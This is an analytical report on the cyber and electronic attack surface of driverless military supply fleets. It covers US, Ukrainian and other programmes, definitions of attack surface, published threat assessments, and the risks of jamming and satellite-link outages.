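# The attack surface of networked autonomous military logistics fleets

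## How driverless supply convoys work and who is building them

A driverless supply convoy is a group of military vehicles that carries food, water, fuel or ammunition with nobody aboard some or all of them. The driverless vehicles are usually called unmanned ground vehicles, or UGVs. The term covers both heavy trucks that drive themselves and small tracked carts that a soldier steers remotely from a shelter. Luber and Navas (2025), in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, a Harvard paper with recommendations for the Pentagon's head of acquisition, complain that writers often confuse the two. They reserve the term "autonomous ground vehicle" for a machine that can do at least part of its work without direct human input.

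A driverless supply vehicle replaces the driver with a computer, sensors, one or more radios and usually some distant servers. An enemy can try to interfere with any of these, and the size of the attack surface depends a good deal on the kind of fleet. The United States is preparing a small number of large trucks that drive themselves, while Ukraine already runs tens of thousands of missions a month with small machines that people mostly steer by remote control.

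### One supply run, from order to delivery

The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a few briefing slides from the office that buys the Army's robots, outlines a plan to connect driverless resupply to the command software that logistics staff use. An infantry company's request for water and fuel would then be in the same system as the robot's mission to deliver them. The office also wants a "robotic smart routing network" inside the Army's new command network, and common controls for different makes of vehicle. The slides give little detail, but this setup implies servers that store maps and routes and send them to the vehicles.

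Someone then has to turn the request into a mission by assigning vehicles and a route. Neya Systems, a Pittsburgh firm, sells planning software for this job. It announced a $5.9 million contract in November 2026, in a press release carried by Seapower Magazine as *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026). Uncrewed boats are to carry fuel more than 100 nautical miles to a transfer station on shore, where several UGVs will take it further. One operator is to oversee all the boats and UGVs. Neya argues that a load spread over many vehicles survives the loss of any one of them, which is a fair point about the vehicles, but they all still depend on a single planning system.

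The vehicle may also need a detailed map, and making one takes people. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, reports that drivers at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, are spending the first few weeks of a trial this autumn manually driving self-driving cars to record the roads. Much closer to the fighting, Ukrainian troops scanned a route with a laser, built a 3D map from the scan, and let a ground robot drive almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*.

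Once the truck is moving, most of the sensing and computing happens on board. Luber and Navas list the core technologies as sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning, inertial navigation, and the software that interprets the results. Satellite positioning locates the truck on the map. Inertial navigation measures the truck's turns and accelerations to keep estimating its position when the satellite signal drops out, though the error grows over time. The cameras and lidar detect obstacles that aren't on the map, such as a fallen tree or a fresh crater. The onboard computer combines this data many times a second, compares it with the planned route, and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Some advanced vehicles can navigate without satellite positioning by matching what their cameras see, though Luber and Navas concede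 that rough ground remains harder than roads, where most commercial investment has gone.

A control link, which can be a radio, satellite, cable or mobile connection, carries orders from a control station to the truck and reports back. The station is wherever a person watches and intervenes. Nieberg reports that Forterra, one of the firms in the base tests, offers commanders a live map of every vehicle and a way to adjust the settings for their own base. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) lists what vendors offered the Army for its heavy trucks: communications systems, sensors and computers, screens for command and control, aids for remote driving, and navigation software. Much of that equipment is not carried on the truck.

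Software updates add another connection. Developers keep changing the driving software as they find faults, and the Army wants a standing pipeline to deliver those updates to units in the field. A correction or a mistake made in one place can then reach a whole fleet.

### Leader-follower, waypoints and remote driving

The Army wants its self-driving heavy trucks to work in three modes, so that commanders can pick one to suit the mission. A June 2026 contract notice, available as SamSearch's *AUTONOMOUS TRANSPORT VEHICLE SYSTEM (ATV-S)* (2026), briefly defines these as moving within a formation, following a pre-planned route, and being remotely controlled by a soldier. The modes differ most in what they need from a network.

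In a leader-follower convoy, a person usually drives the first truck and the others drive themselves along its path. Each follower needs steady updates on the leader's path and speed, which it can get from its own sensors, from short-range radio messages sent by the leader, or from both. The network therefore only has to reach about the length of the convoy. The convoy can carry on without contact with headquarters if the lead driver knows the way, but the drawback is that a soldier is still in the front truck.

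In waypoint navigation, onboard software drives the truck along a route of points that staff set in advance or send during the trip. Of the three modes, it relies least on a connection while the truck is moving. In principle, a truck with a good map and a good position estimate can finish the run with its transmitter off, since satellite positioning only requires it to receive signals. It still needs a connection beforehand to receive the route and the map, and during the trip if staff are to change the plan, for example because a bridge ahead is out. The Ukrainian run on the laser-scanned route is an example of this mode. According to Mukhina, the crew stayed at work during that run and used the time to watch for mines and Russian drones.

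Teleoperation, or remote driving, needs the most from the communications link, because the vehicle has to send back usable video continuously and the driver's commands have to arrive without much delay. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb-disposal technician, describes the difficulty in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In Afghanistan in 2013, he spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras gave a clear view of what the tracks were about to hit, so every few metres he stopped, switched between grainy pictures and tried to work out the shape of the ground. Ukrainian crews now drive vehicles remotely over satellite links (including Starlink), line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable and airborne relays, choosing among them according to range, terrain and jamming.

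The modes can be mixed on a single trip. A truck might follow waypoints along a quiet road, then hand over to a remote driver for the last few hundred metres, where somebody has to find the right gap in a tree line. The fleet's network has to support every mode it uses, so if the last stretch always depends on video, the network must be able to carry video even though waypoint driving demands little of it.

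### The US Army's self-driving heavy truck

The Army's largest supply programme of this kind is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), a kit of hardware and software added to an existing truck, the Palletized Load System (PLS). The PLS carries about 15 tonnes and uses a hydraulic arm to pick up and set down its own cargo rack.

ATV-S is a second attempt. An Army research centre began fitting robotic kits to PLS trucks in 2017, and the truck's maker, Oshkosh, later won $49 million to install kits on 70 of them, with options for up to 150, according to Defense Daily's *Oshkosh Receives $49 Million To Automate Army Loading Trucks*. That effort focused on leader-follower convoys, and Luber and Navas consider it a success because it proved driverless convoys feasible. In 2023 the Army began winding down the work and returned the trucks to the fleet without their autonomy kits, according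 to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. It then sought commercial technology.

It did so through the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms. The unit ran the search under yet another name, the Ground Expeditionary Autonomous Retrofit System or GEARS, which turns up in trade coverage such as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Navigation Kits*. In December 2023 the Army announced $14.8 million in awards to three firms: Carnegie Robotics, Neya Systems, and Robotic Research Autonomous Industries, which has since become Forterra. Higgins sets out the plan:

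- Each of the three would build four prototypes for demonstrations in fiscal 2024.
- Up to two firms would go on to formal Army tests, with two more prototypes each.
- One winner would add 35 to its six, making 41 trucks for the first unit.

The Army narrowed the competition to Carnegie and Forterra in autumn 2024 but did not disclose this until February 2025, when officials mentioned it at an industry conference. Major General Michelle Donahue, who ran the Army's sustainment centre, said there that she expected divisional truck companies to raise their sustained throughput by 50 per cent. No public test result supports that figure, but driverless trucks could move more because they don't have to stop for drivers to sleep, and Higgins lists ending work and rest cycles among the programme's aims.

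Carnegie won in the spring of 2026. In June the Army published a notice asking only Carnegie for a proposal for a ten-year production contract. The contract is "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity", so the Army can order kits as it needs them over the ten years, and the notice does not commit it to a fleet of any particular size.

The Army's target date for giving soldiers the first trucks, which will be prototypes, has shifted. Early in 2025 the Army was aiming for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27*, though Donahue warned that a stalled budget could stretch the wait to 24 months. Shortly before the Army chose Carnegie, the target was early fiscal 2028 (late 2027), according to Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*. The most recent report, Defense Daily's *Army Picks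 Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*, says a unit will get prototypes by the middle of fiscal 2027, or roughly spring 2027. These changes are a reason not to rely too heavily on the latest date.

### Smaller vehicles, and ordinary cars

The Marine Corps has gone straight to production, on a small scale. In June 2026 it bought "about a dozen" vehicles from Overland AI, a Seattle firm, for $20 million, with delivery in about nine months. The firm's chief executive, Byron Boots, says in Seck (2026), *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, that they will start by bringing supplies to the other vehicles in a mobile anti-drone system, and that the Marines may build on that. Williams (2026), *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*, also links the purchase to air defence units. Boots would not confirm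 the model, but the firm's pictures showed its ULTRA, which carries about 1,000 pounds.

Both headlines call this a first, but Boots claimed only that no other ground autonomy company had been the lead contractor on a US military production agreement. A year earlier, Luber and Navas had already counted the Marines' ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed missile carrier, among the very few autonomous vehicles in production.

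The Army has several programmes for the same short, dangerous distance between support units and the front:

- In August 2026 it picked six firms for its Infantry Last Tactical Mile programme, which covers supplies and casualty evacuation. Each firm owes four prototypes, and a unit will try them out at the start of 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026).
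- The same month brought Project SUSTAINMENT, with five firms, for medium-sized supply vehicles on high-risk routes. Molinelli (2026), in *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, lists Carnegie Robotics among them.
- Supply-hauling robots are also due for cold-weather experiments at Camp Ripley in Minnesota, as Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, reported at the start of December.

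Many of the same companies recur across these programmes. Overland and Forterra are both in the infantry programme, Forterra was the runner-up for the heavy truck, and American Rheinmetall is in both the infantry programme and Project SUSTAINMENT. A handful of suppliers may therefore provide the software for a large share of the American fleet, even if the vehicles look different.

The tests at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood in Texas, by contrast, use commercial cars and vans intended for driving on base. They are part of a challenge that the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit launched in May 2026 with up to $30 million in prizes. The challenge is aimed at the Pentagon's fleet of more than 150,000 "non-tactical" vehicles, the sedans, vans and trucks that take trainees to the ranges and water to field exercises. Five companies or pairs of companies reached the current stage. The first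 vehicles arrived at Fort Benning on November 4.

Nieberg describes a cautious schedule at Fort Benning. People first drive the routes to map them, and then the companies run development and safety tests through the end of 2026. They will test every vehicle with a safety driver on board before any goes fully driverless. The routes exclude the airfield, the ammunition supply points and the tactical compounds. Forterra plans for soldiers to call a car through an app. These tests can show whether the software copes with traffic on a base, but not much about how it would handle a supply run under jamming.

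### Ukraine's much larger fleet

Ukraine adopted cheap, simple ground robots first and in large numbers because of drones. Denys Perch, who commands a Ukrainian territorial defence brigade, says in Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine’s front now* that drones dominate a strip 15 to 20 kilometres deep on the busiest sectors. Pickups can no longer reach forward positions and a large armoured vehicle draws dozens of drones, so small ground robots carry the supplies.

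According to Rivero, Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 UGVs to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before. The Ukrainian defence ministry then planned to contract another 25,000 in the first half of 2026. The Insider's *Robots in arms* says this is twice the number for all of 2025, which would mean about 12,500 were contracted that year, fewer than Rivero's 15,000 deliveries. The mismatch is not a serious concern, because deliveries and contracts are different measures and some units may also get robots by other routes. More than 280 companies are now in the market.

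The Insider reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 10,000 missions in April 2026, up from 2,900 in November 2025, but does not specify what kind. The ministry's figure for April is 11,028, which covers only logistics and evacuation. Ukrainian robots also lay and clear mines, carry jammers and fire machine guns. Major Volodymyr Rovensky, a Ukrainian army officer, told reporters that logistics and evacuation made up 47 per cent of all UGV missions, engineering about 25 per cent, and combat and special tasks the rest. If that share held in April, the total for the month would have been about 23,000. Because the ministry counts cargo runs together with the evacuation of wounded soldiers, the number of supply runs alone is lower than the figures below, by an unknown amount.

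| Month, 2026 | Logistics and evacuation missions by UGV |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |
| November | 31,769 |

Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) reports the ministry's figures up to October. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* gives the November figure and a total of 203,019 missions for the eleven months. The number of missions per month more than quadrupled over that time. It rose by only 371 in November, after six months of gains between about 2,600 and 5,200, but one month is not enough to show that growth has levelled off.

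The numbers come from a government at war, so their reliability is open to question. Units log each mission in DELTA, the Ukrainian battlefield management system, and specialists from Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, check the entries. Units also earn points for verified missions and can spend them on new robots, so they have a good reason to record every trip. Some of the early growth may reflect better record-keeping. But the number of units using ground robots also rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, which is hard to attribute to record-keeping.

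Each mission carries little cargo. A Termit, one of the common Ukrainian models, carries around 200 kilograms. Even if all of November's 31,769 missions had carried that much, they would have moved roughly 6,400 tonnes, which a PLS truck could move in about 420 trips. This hardly matters to the soldiers being supplied, because no truck would reach them. Rivero writes that UGVs handle 80 per cent of logistics operations in the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90 per cent in the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants robots to do all frontline logistics.

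In the largest publicly known driverless supply effort, people still steer the vehicles remotely on nearly all missions, and each of those missions depends on a working link between the operator and the vehicle. The run on the laser-scanned route made news in late November 2026 because nobody was steering.

### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's public programme is Project THESEUS, through which the British Army has been looking at automated resupply over the last stretch to the front. Luber and Navas use it as the British case in their comparison of autonomous logistics in foreign militaries. Like the American efforts, it belongs to a peacetime army that can experiment before it buys in bulk.

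Public accounts of these fleets mostly describe China as a manufacturer. Most of the ground robots that Russia tried out in 2023 and 2024 were modified Chinese machines, according to The Insider, and Russian makers still get most of their components from China. Luber and Navas classify the Chinese military's own work on ground vehicles as preparation for a future war.

Russia has the second large fleet in use. Its best-known model, the tracked Kuryer, is a close equivalent of the Termit and comes in cargo and armed versions. Researchers have identified 32 Russian models and documented at least 20 of them in combat. The size of the fleet is less clear. By April 1, 2026, analysts who count only losses with photographic or video evidence had found 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian ground robots knocked out, which The Insider took as a sign that Russia used far fewer. Ukraine has since claimed more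 than 4,000 hits on Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*), but the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally for the whole war was 3,213 on November 23. A count for one year can't exceed a count for the whole war if both measure the same thing, so perhaps one includes robots that were damaged and recovered. Even the lower figure, if roughly right, means that Russia has sent thousands of ground robots to the front.

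## What counts as the attack surface of a fleet

A self-driving American truck and a Ukrainian cart that a soldier steers over Starlink give an enemy different openings. Security engineers call the sum of such openings the attack surface, but they use the phrase loosely. Michael Howard introduced it to software in a magazine article in 2003. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that contain the phrase and found that 71 per cent neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions it found fell into six groups and were applied to anything from one function in a program to a whole computer network. The paper advises people to choose a definition that suits their field. For these vehicles, that means one that covers radio signals and sensors as well as logins.

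### Four terms and one truck

The public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* just as broadly, as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data ..." it. The entry gives three nearly identical versions of this definition, one of them from a report by US government auditors on weapons cybersecurity.

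A truck's attack surface includes every point where an attacker can enter its systems, cause an effect on them, or extract data from them. An attacker who logs in to the truck's computer enters it. One who jams its radio causes an effect without entering anything, and one who works out its position from its transmissions extracts data without changing anything. A list of login points would cover only the first attacker.

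If a self-driving truck carrying fuel to a battalion receives route changes by radio, its radio receiver is part of the attack surface, whether or not an enemy is nearby.

Now suppose the truck's software does not properly check who sent a route change. That is a vulnerability, which most of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry describe as a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger. The possible arrival of a false route change is a threat, since NIST's *threat* entry mostly uses the word for circumstances or events that could do harm. The enemy unit that might send the message is the "threat source". In everyday usage, people call the enemy itself the threat, which is mostly harmless as long as the reader knows which meaning is intended.

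Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is, according to the most common definition in NIST's *risk* entry. For the fuel truck, the risk depends on what the battalion loses if the fuel goes to the wrong place and on the chance that an enemy can and will send the message.

The four can change independently. An update that makes the truck check the sender removes the vulnerability, but the receiver stays on the attack surface. On a training range in Texas, the truck has the same attack surface and vulnerabilities but far less risk, because no hostile army is within radio range. If the truck carries ammunition instead of fuel, the risk may rise even though the truck itself hasn't changed.

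### Why a count of entry points is not a measure of danger

The best-known attempt to put a number on an attack surface comes from Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, who developed it at Carnegie Mellon University with money from the US Army Research Office, among others. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, start with the things an attacker can use to get data into a system or out of it. They sort these into three kinds:

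- Methods are pieces of program code that take in data from outside or send data out. On a truck, one would be the routine that reads an incoming route.
- Channels are the connections an attacker can use to reach the system, such as the truck's radio link.
- Data items are stored files or settings that both the system and an outsider can reach. A map file that a distant server writes and the truck later reads would count.

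Each item then gets a score, which is the damage it could do divided by the effort of reaching it. The damage score for a method depends on its privileges, since code with full control of the computer is worse to lose than code with few rights. For a channel it depends on what sort of data the connection lets through, and for a stored item on its type, because a file can contain a program and a simple setting cannot. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker has to obtain beforehand. The measure of the whole system is a set of three totals:

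**(sum of damage ÷ effort for all methods, the same sum for all channels, the same sum for all data items)**

The totals stay separate, so one product can come out better on channels and worse on data.

Manadhata and colleagues call a plain count of these items "naive" and "misleading" because it treats all of them as equally dangerous. In an invented example, one truck has five channels, each of which an attacker could use to do 1 unit of damage for 5 units of effort. Another truck has a single channel, for driving orders, which an attacker could use to do 10 units of damage for 2 units of effort. By a plain count, the first truck's attack surface is five times as large as the second's. Dividing damage by effort for each channel and adding the results gives 1 for the first truck and 5 for the second, so the second truck has the larger attack surface.

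The weighted measure has limits too. A large total means that an attacker who finds a fault is likely to need less effort and do more damage, not that the software has many faults. The scores also depend on the numbers someone assigns to each level of privilege and access, so the researchers tested how far different numbers changed the results. Their evidence comes from settings quite unlike a truck. They tried the method on two email servers and two file-transfer programs, surveyed twenty expert system administrators, and checked it against two years of Microsoft security bulletins.

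The researchers also intend the measure only for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one product. The Army could use something like it to compare this year's software for its heavy truck with last year's, or two firms' kits for the same vehicle, but not to rank a 15-tonne truck against a small Ukrainian cart. The damage scores cover technical harm, such as an attacker gaining control of a computer, and leave out what the loss would cost the owner, though they say the framework could include that.

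Shrinking the attack surface does not always improve security. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software shrinks the attack surface but may leave the system less secure. The survey also discusses measuring only the parts that attackers have used in the past. This suits the study of old incidents but may mislead about the future, since an enemy can start using a part that no one has attacked before.

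The same difficulty arises with supply robots. Ukrainian crews choose among satellite, radio, fibre-optic and relayed links. Each additional link gives an attacker another way in, but it also lets the crew keep control of the robot when jamming knocks out the first. Counting entry points would rate a robot with one link as safer, even though it may well be the one lost in a heavily jammed area.

### The Volpe Center's remotely assisted truck

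Engineers who assess real vehicles tend to work from scenarios. They describe the system, think through what an attacker could do to it, and judge how severe and how likely each case is. The US Transportation Department's Volpe Center has done this for a remotely assisted truck, and its *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (March 2026) summarises the work.

The truck is a notional civilian freight vehicle that the team defined through research and talks with government experts and industry developers. It drives itself and watches for obstacles. When it meets something it cannot handle, such as a complicated construction zone, a person in a control centre sends it a few waypoints to follow but does not steer it. The Army wants its heavy trucks to follow planned routes and accept remote control, so the civilian design is reasonably similar to the military one, although a soldier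 may have to do the driving.

The Volpe Center team followed ISO/SAE 21434, the industry standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, and produced a definition of the system, a threat and risk assessment, and a "cybersecurity concept", which is a broad outline of protections. The definition includes the system's boundary. The team put the control centre inside it and examined physical and remote attacks on both the centre and the truck. A boundary around the truck alone would have excluded the operator's desk from the analysis.

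They identified more than 90 cybersecurity threat scenarios and 24 potential mitigations. The mitigations focus on secure communications, login controls, better-protected workstations for remote operators, and keeping the command channel working under stress. There are roughly four scenarios for each mitigation, so many of the measures presumably address several scenarios.

The figure of 90 depends on how finely the team divided its cases, and another team might describe the same truck with 40 or 200. The article doesn't rank the scenarios, so readers can't tell how many were serious, and nobody attacked an actual truck. The team also chose its priorities to fit commercial trucking, where hauliers don't normally face military jamming. The range of places that needed protection does carry over to military fleets. For example, one of the four areas of mitigation covers operators' workstations,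 which stay in a building.

### An early study of military supply trucks

Bates had done a similar analysis of military supply vehicles in 2019, on a much smaller scale, in *Driverless Vehicle Security*, a master's thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London. The thesis considered self-driving supply trucks crossing a mostly desert war zone. Little had been published about military vehicles, so Bates gathered published attacks on civilian cars, consulted experts, and asked which attacks would help an enemy achieve something useful.

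The scoring came from HEAVENS, an existing security model for vehicles. It gives each attack a threat level, based on the expertise, knowledge, equipment, money and opportunity it requires, and an impact level, based on the harm it would do. A table then converts the two levels into a rating.

Bates adapted the impact scores for war. In the original model, the top score for safety or financial harm is ten times the top score for operational harm. Bates lowered the top safety score to three times the operational one, because a desert has few bystanders and soldiers there are already in mortal danger. The paper also lowered the financial score to match the operational one, arguing that a government covers an army's losses. Bates added a score for political harm, having in mind how unsuitable armoured vehicles had damaged troops' morale a decade earlier.

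The thesis scored 25 entries under five enemy objectives:

| Enemy objective | Entries | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a vehicle, troops or supplies | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Return a captured vehicle to its base to infect others | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cause confusion and break command | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Spy on the force through its vehicles | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Disable or destroy a vehicle | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

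The table contains 18 distinct attacks, because the seven in the last row are repeated from the first and scored again for a different purpose. Using a captured vehicle to infect others had the highest impact level, but it was rated only a medium risk because it would be very hard to do.

The three high ratings all went to simple attacks: an enemy listens to troops talking in the truck, an enemy obtains a record of where the truck has been, or a person steps in front of the truck, which stops as a civilian car would and can then be captured. Bates recommends preventing the eavesdropping by removing the entertainment system and its microphones, which a truck with nobody aboard doesn't need. The travel record could be wiped after every mission, but the pedestrian is much harder to deal with.

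These ratings are one student's judgement, and some of the assumptions raise them. Bates assumed that the enemy would always manage to take a truck away once it had stopped, and that a military truck would treat pedestrians as a civilian one does. Bates also expected supply trucks to work in less hostile territory than other military vehicles, but in Ukraine the small supply robots work on the most dangerous stretch. People steer nearly all of these robots, so the operator usually decides whether to stop for someone. The pedestrian problem mainly affects vehicles that drive themselves, such as the American heavy truck when it follows waypoints.

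### Is a truck's good behaviour part of its attack surface?

The pedestrian case is hard to classify because the truck worked as designed when it detected a person and stopped. Many engineers would hesitate to call that a security problem, and the official definitions conflict on whether it is one.

One definition in NIST's *vulnerability* entry requires an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software", which would exclude a truck designed to always stop for people. Another definition in the entry would include the truck, because it covers any "characteristic of design" that leaves a system open to disruption. *Vulnerability*, a guide from CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of software faults, also accepts design decisions as a cause. Under the guide, a behaviour is a vulnerability if it lets somebody violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. An army surely has an unwritten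 policy that strangers must not be able to halt its ammunition trucks. It also has a policy of not running over civilians, and a truck that always stops can satisfy only this second policy.

By definition, the truck's cameras and other sensors are part of the attack surface, because they are points on its boundary that a person in the road can use to cause an effect. The stopping rule determines what the person can achieve through them, so an assessment has to consider the sensors and the rule together. The measure by Manadhata and colleagues supports much the same conclusion. It counts effort in access rights, and a pedestrian needs none, so even moderate damage would give a high score. An inventory of radios, sockets and passwords would have missed this risk, which is one of the three highest in the thesis.

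A vehicle's designed behaviour counts as part of the attack surface if an outsider can trigger it to some purpose. This includes fallback behaviour, meaning what a vehicle is set to do when it loses its link or its position, since an enemy can cause that loss from outside. It excludes the way a truck changes gear, which an outsider cannot normally exploit.

The Army was concerned early on about weaknesses in the vehicle's own decision making. *Assessing autonomy vulnerabilities in military vehicles* (Lennon and Childers, 2017) uses the Army's earlier driverless resupply programme to illustrate a way of looking for them. It describes the process without disclosing any weakness in the vehicles.

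Such a behaviour is easier to find than to correct. Bates considers teaching the truck to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians and from people who are surrendering, but an enemy could fake a surrender. The truck could instead stop for people only inside designated safe zones. A child playing on the road outside a zone would then be in mortal danger, whereas a human driver would quickly recognise a child. Bates leaves the problem open, but suggests that the truck alert headquarters when it stops unexpectedly, which would at least give somebody the chance to step in.

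### The truck, the convoy and the fleet

A fleet's attack surface includes its trucks, the links between them and the systems they all depend on. *A Simulation Framework for Evaluating the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2023) notes that the network inside such a vehicle is often part of a larger one, which may include a ground station, other autonomous systems or remote servers. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025), a survey of the civilian field, divides the subject into communication within a vehicle and communication between vehicles. A military fleet needs a third category for the things that all its vehicles depend on. A useful way to sort these is by how many trucks an enemy could affect with one successful attack.

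| Part of the surface | What it includes | Likely reach of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to each vehicle | Sensors, radios, onboard computers, maintenance socket, stored maps and travel records, stopping and fallback rules | One truck |
| Passes between vehicles | The leader's path and speed, shared sensor readings | One convoy |
| Shared by the fleet | Planning servers, control stations, communications network, software updates, suppliers, workshops | Up to every truck |

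The part of the attack surface that belongs to each vehicle has the most components. According to Bates, a modern vehicle has 70 to 100 small computers and about 100 million lines of software. At Carnegie Mellon's average of 6,000 defects per million lines, that makes about 600,000 defects per vehicle. The estimate is crude, and most of the defects are probably harmless or out of an attacker's reach. The layout of the vehicle's internal network affects how many an attacker can reach. In many vehicles one network connects everything, so an intruder in a minor component may get to the ones that control the driving. Bates proposes separate networks, as in aircraft, but warns that designers have to include them from the start. This may not be possible for the Army's heavy truck, which is an older vehicle with a driving kit added.

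How much data vehicles exchange depends on how they drive. Vehicles in a leader-follower convoy can exchange data continuously, while a remotely steered cart working alone may exchange none with other carts. Exchanging data can also protect the vehicles because, as Bates notes, several trucks that compare sensor readings are harder to deceive than one.

Some items fit in more than one row. Every truck has its own satellite positioning receiver, for example, but all the receivers rely on the same signals, so a false signal could give every truck within range a wrong position. Software updates are similar because each truck has its own copy of the program, but all the copies come from a common source.

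The shared part of the attack surface also includes suppliers, workshops and driving software. Bates says a defective component from a single supplier could disable a whole fleet, and reports that the British military likes to rely on one supplier with certified security. Bates would rather see several suppliers, separate workshops for different groups of vehicles, and more than one version of the driving software. If a fleet ran ten versions in equal numbers and one failed, nine trucks in ten would keep running, but the army would have to test and update all ten versions.

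## Losing the control link: jamming, outages and cut-offs

When a driverless supply vehicle loses its control link, orders stop reaching it and its reports stop reaching the control station. Engineers call this denial. In deception, the vehicle instead receives a false signal or message. A truck that expects a message every second can detect silence and switch to its fallback behaviour, but it has no reason to do so if it accepts a false order.

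Denial of the control link is often partial. The link may lose half its data or deliver it two seconds late. An operator could not steer a vehicle by video over such a link but could still send it one new waypoint.

A control link can go silent because an enemy jams it, because equipment fails, or because the company or government behind the service withdraws it. A truck may detect the same loss of signal in each case, but the remedies differ. A jammer covers a limited area, so driving out of that area may help, as may switching to another link. A failed network normally comes back once engineers repair it. If a provider cuts off a user, the user has to persuade the provider to restore service or find a substitute.

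### Jamming

A radio receiver has to pick the operator's signal out of background noise, and a jammer adds so much noise that the receiver can't. Distance matters as well as power, because in open space a signal's power falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles. A cart four kilometres from its operator receives a sixteenth of the power it received at one kilometre, and less if hills or buildings are in the way. The cart is also usually getting closer to the enemy's jammers as it drives, so the link tends to be weakest where the cart delivers its cargo to the soldiers.

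Jamming can also block one direction of a link without blocking the other. A jammer close to the cart mainly blocks the operator's orders, so the operator may still receive clear video from the cart but be unable to steer it.

In his Modern War Institute essay, Rivero writes that Ukrainian crews still struggle to keep reliable links. He blames intense Russian jamming and "electronic fratricide", meaning interference from the crews' own side. Armies can't easily avoid this interference, because soldiers near the front rely on jammers for protection against enemy drones. Workshops inside Ukrainian brigades continually change frequencies and software to keep radio links working as Russian methods change.

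Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, uses close to 10,000 satellites in low orbit. Its terminals communicate with the sky rather than along the ground, which makes them harder to jam from the ground. However, four Ukrainian drone commanders and pilots told Reuters that Russian forces had installed jammers near towns and military facilities, including some that can disrupt Starlink, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026). The crews were describing aircraft that attack targets behind Russian lines, not carts that bring supplies to Ukrainian positions, but their account still makes it unwise to treat a satellite link as immune to jamming.

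### Outages and overloaded networks

Terrain or buildings alone can break a control link. Rivero's bomb-disposal team in Afghanistan regularly lost contact with its robot around buildings and ditches, and this was the team's most common cause of mission failure. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand, which the robot was meant to prevent.

A satellite link avoids many of these obstacles, but it makes the vehicle depend on a network that can fail everywhere at once. In August 2025, the US Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when Starlink went down worldwide. About two dozen boats drifted for almost an hour while their operators could not reach them. The outage also cut off millions of ordinary users and was not aimed at the boats. Reuters found the incident in internal Navy documents, and Marine Link published the Reuters account as *Starlink Outage Exposes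 Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

The Navy had earlier warnings. In April 2025 it ran a series of tests with unmanned boats and flying drones, and Starlink struggled because controlling many vehicles at once took so much data. The Navy's safety report concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also attributed problems to Silvus radios and a Viasat network system, so replacing Starlink would not have fixed every problem. In the weeks before the August outage, intermittent connection problems disrupted another series of tests, and the causes were not immediately clear.

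The April problem applies to any convoy that relies on remote driving. Rivero reports that Starlink terminals in Ukraine often provide as little as 10 megabits per second, which gives poor video. Five carts sharing one such connection would each get 2 megabits per second. A fleet may therefore work well in a demonstration with one vehicle but badly with ten, even without enemy interference.

Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, argues that the Navy should accept the risk of relying on Starlink because it is cheap and works nearly everywhere. That is reasonable for boats on a test range, which can usually drift for an hour without much harm. The argument is weaker for supply vehicles within reach of enemy drones, unless they have a second link. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Reuters that the department uses several resilient systems,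 but Starlink was a single point of failure for the boats in the August test.

### SpaceX blocks unregistered terminals

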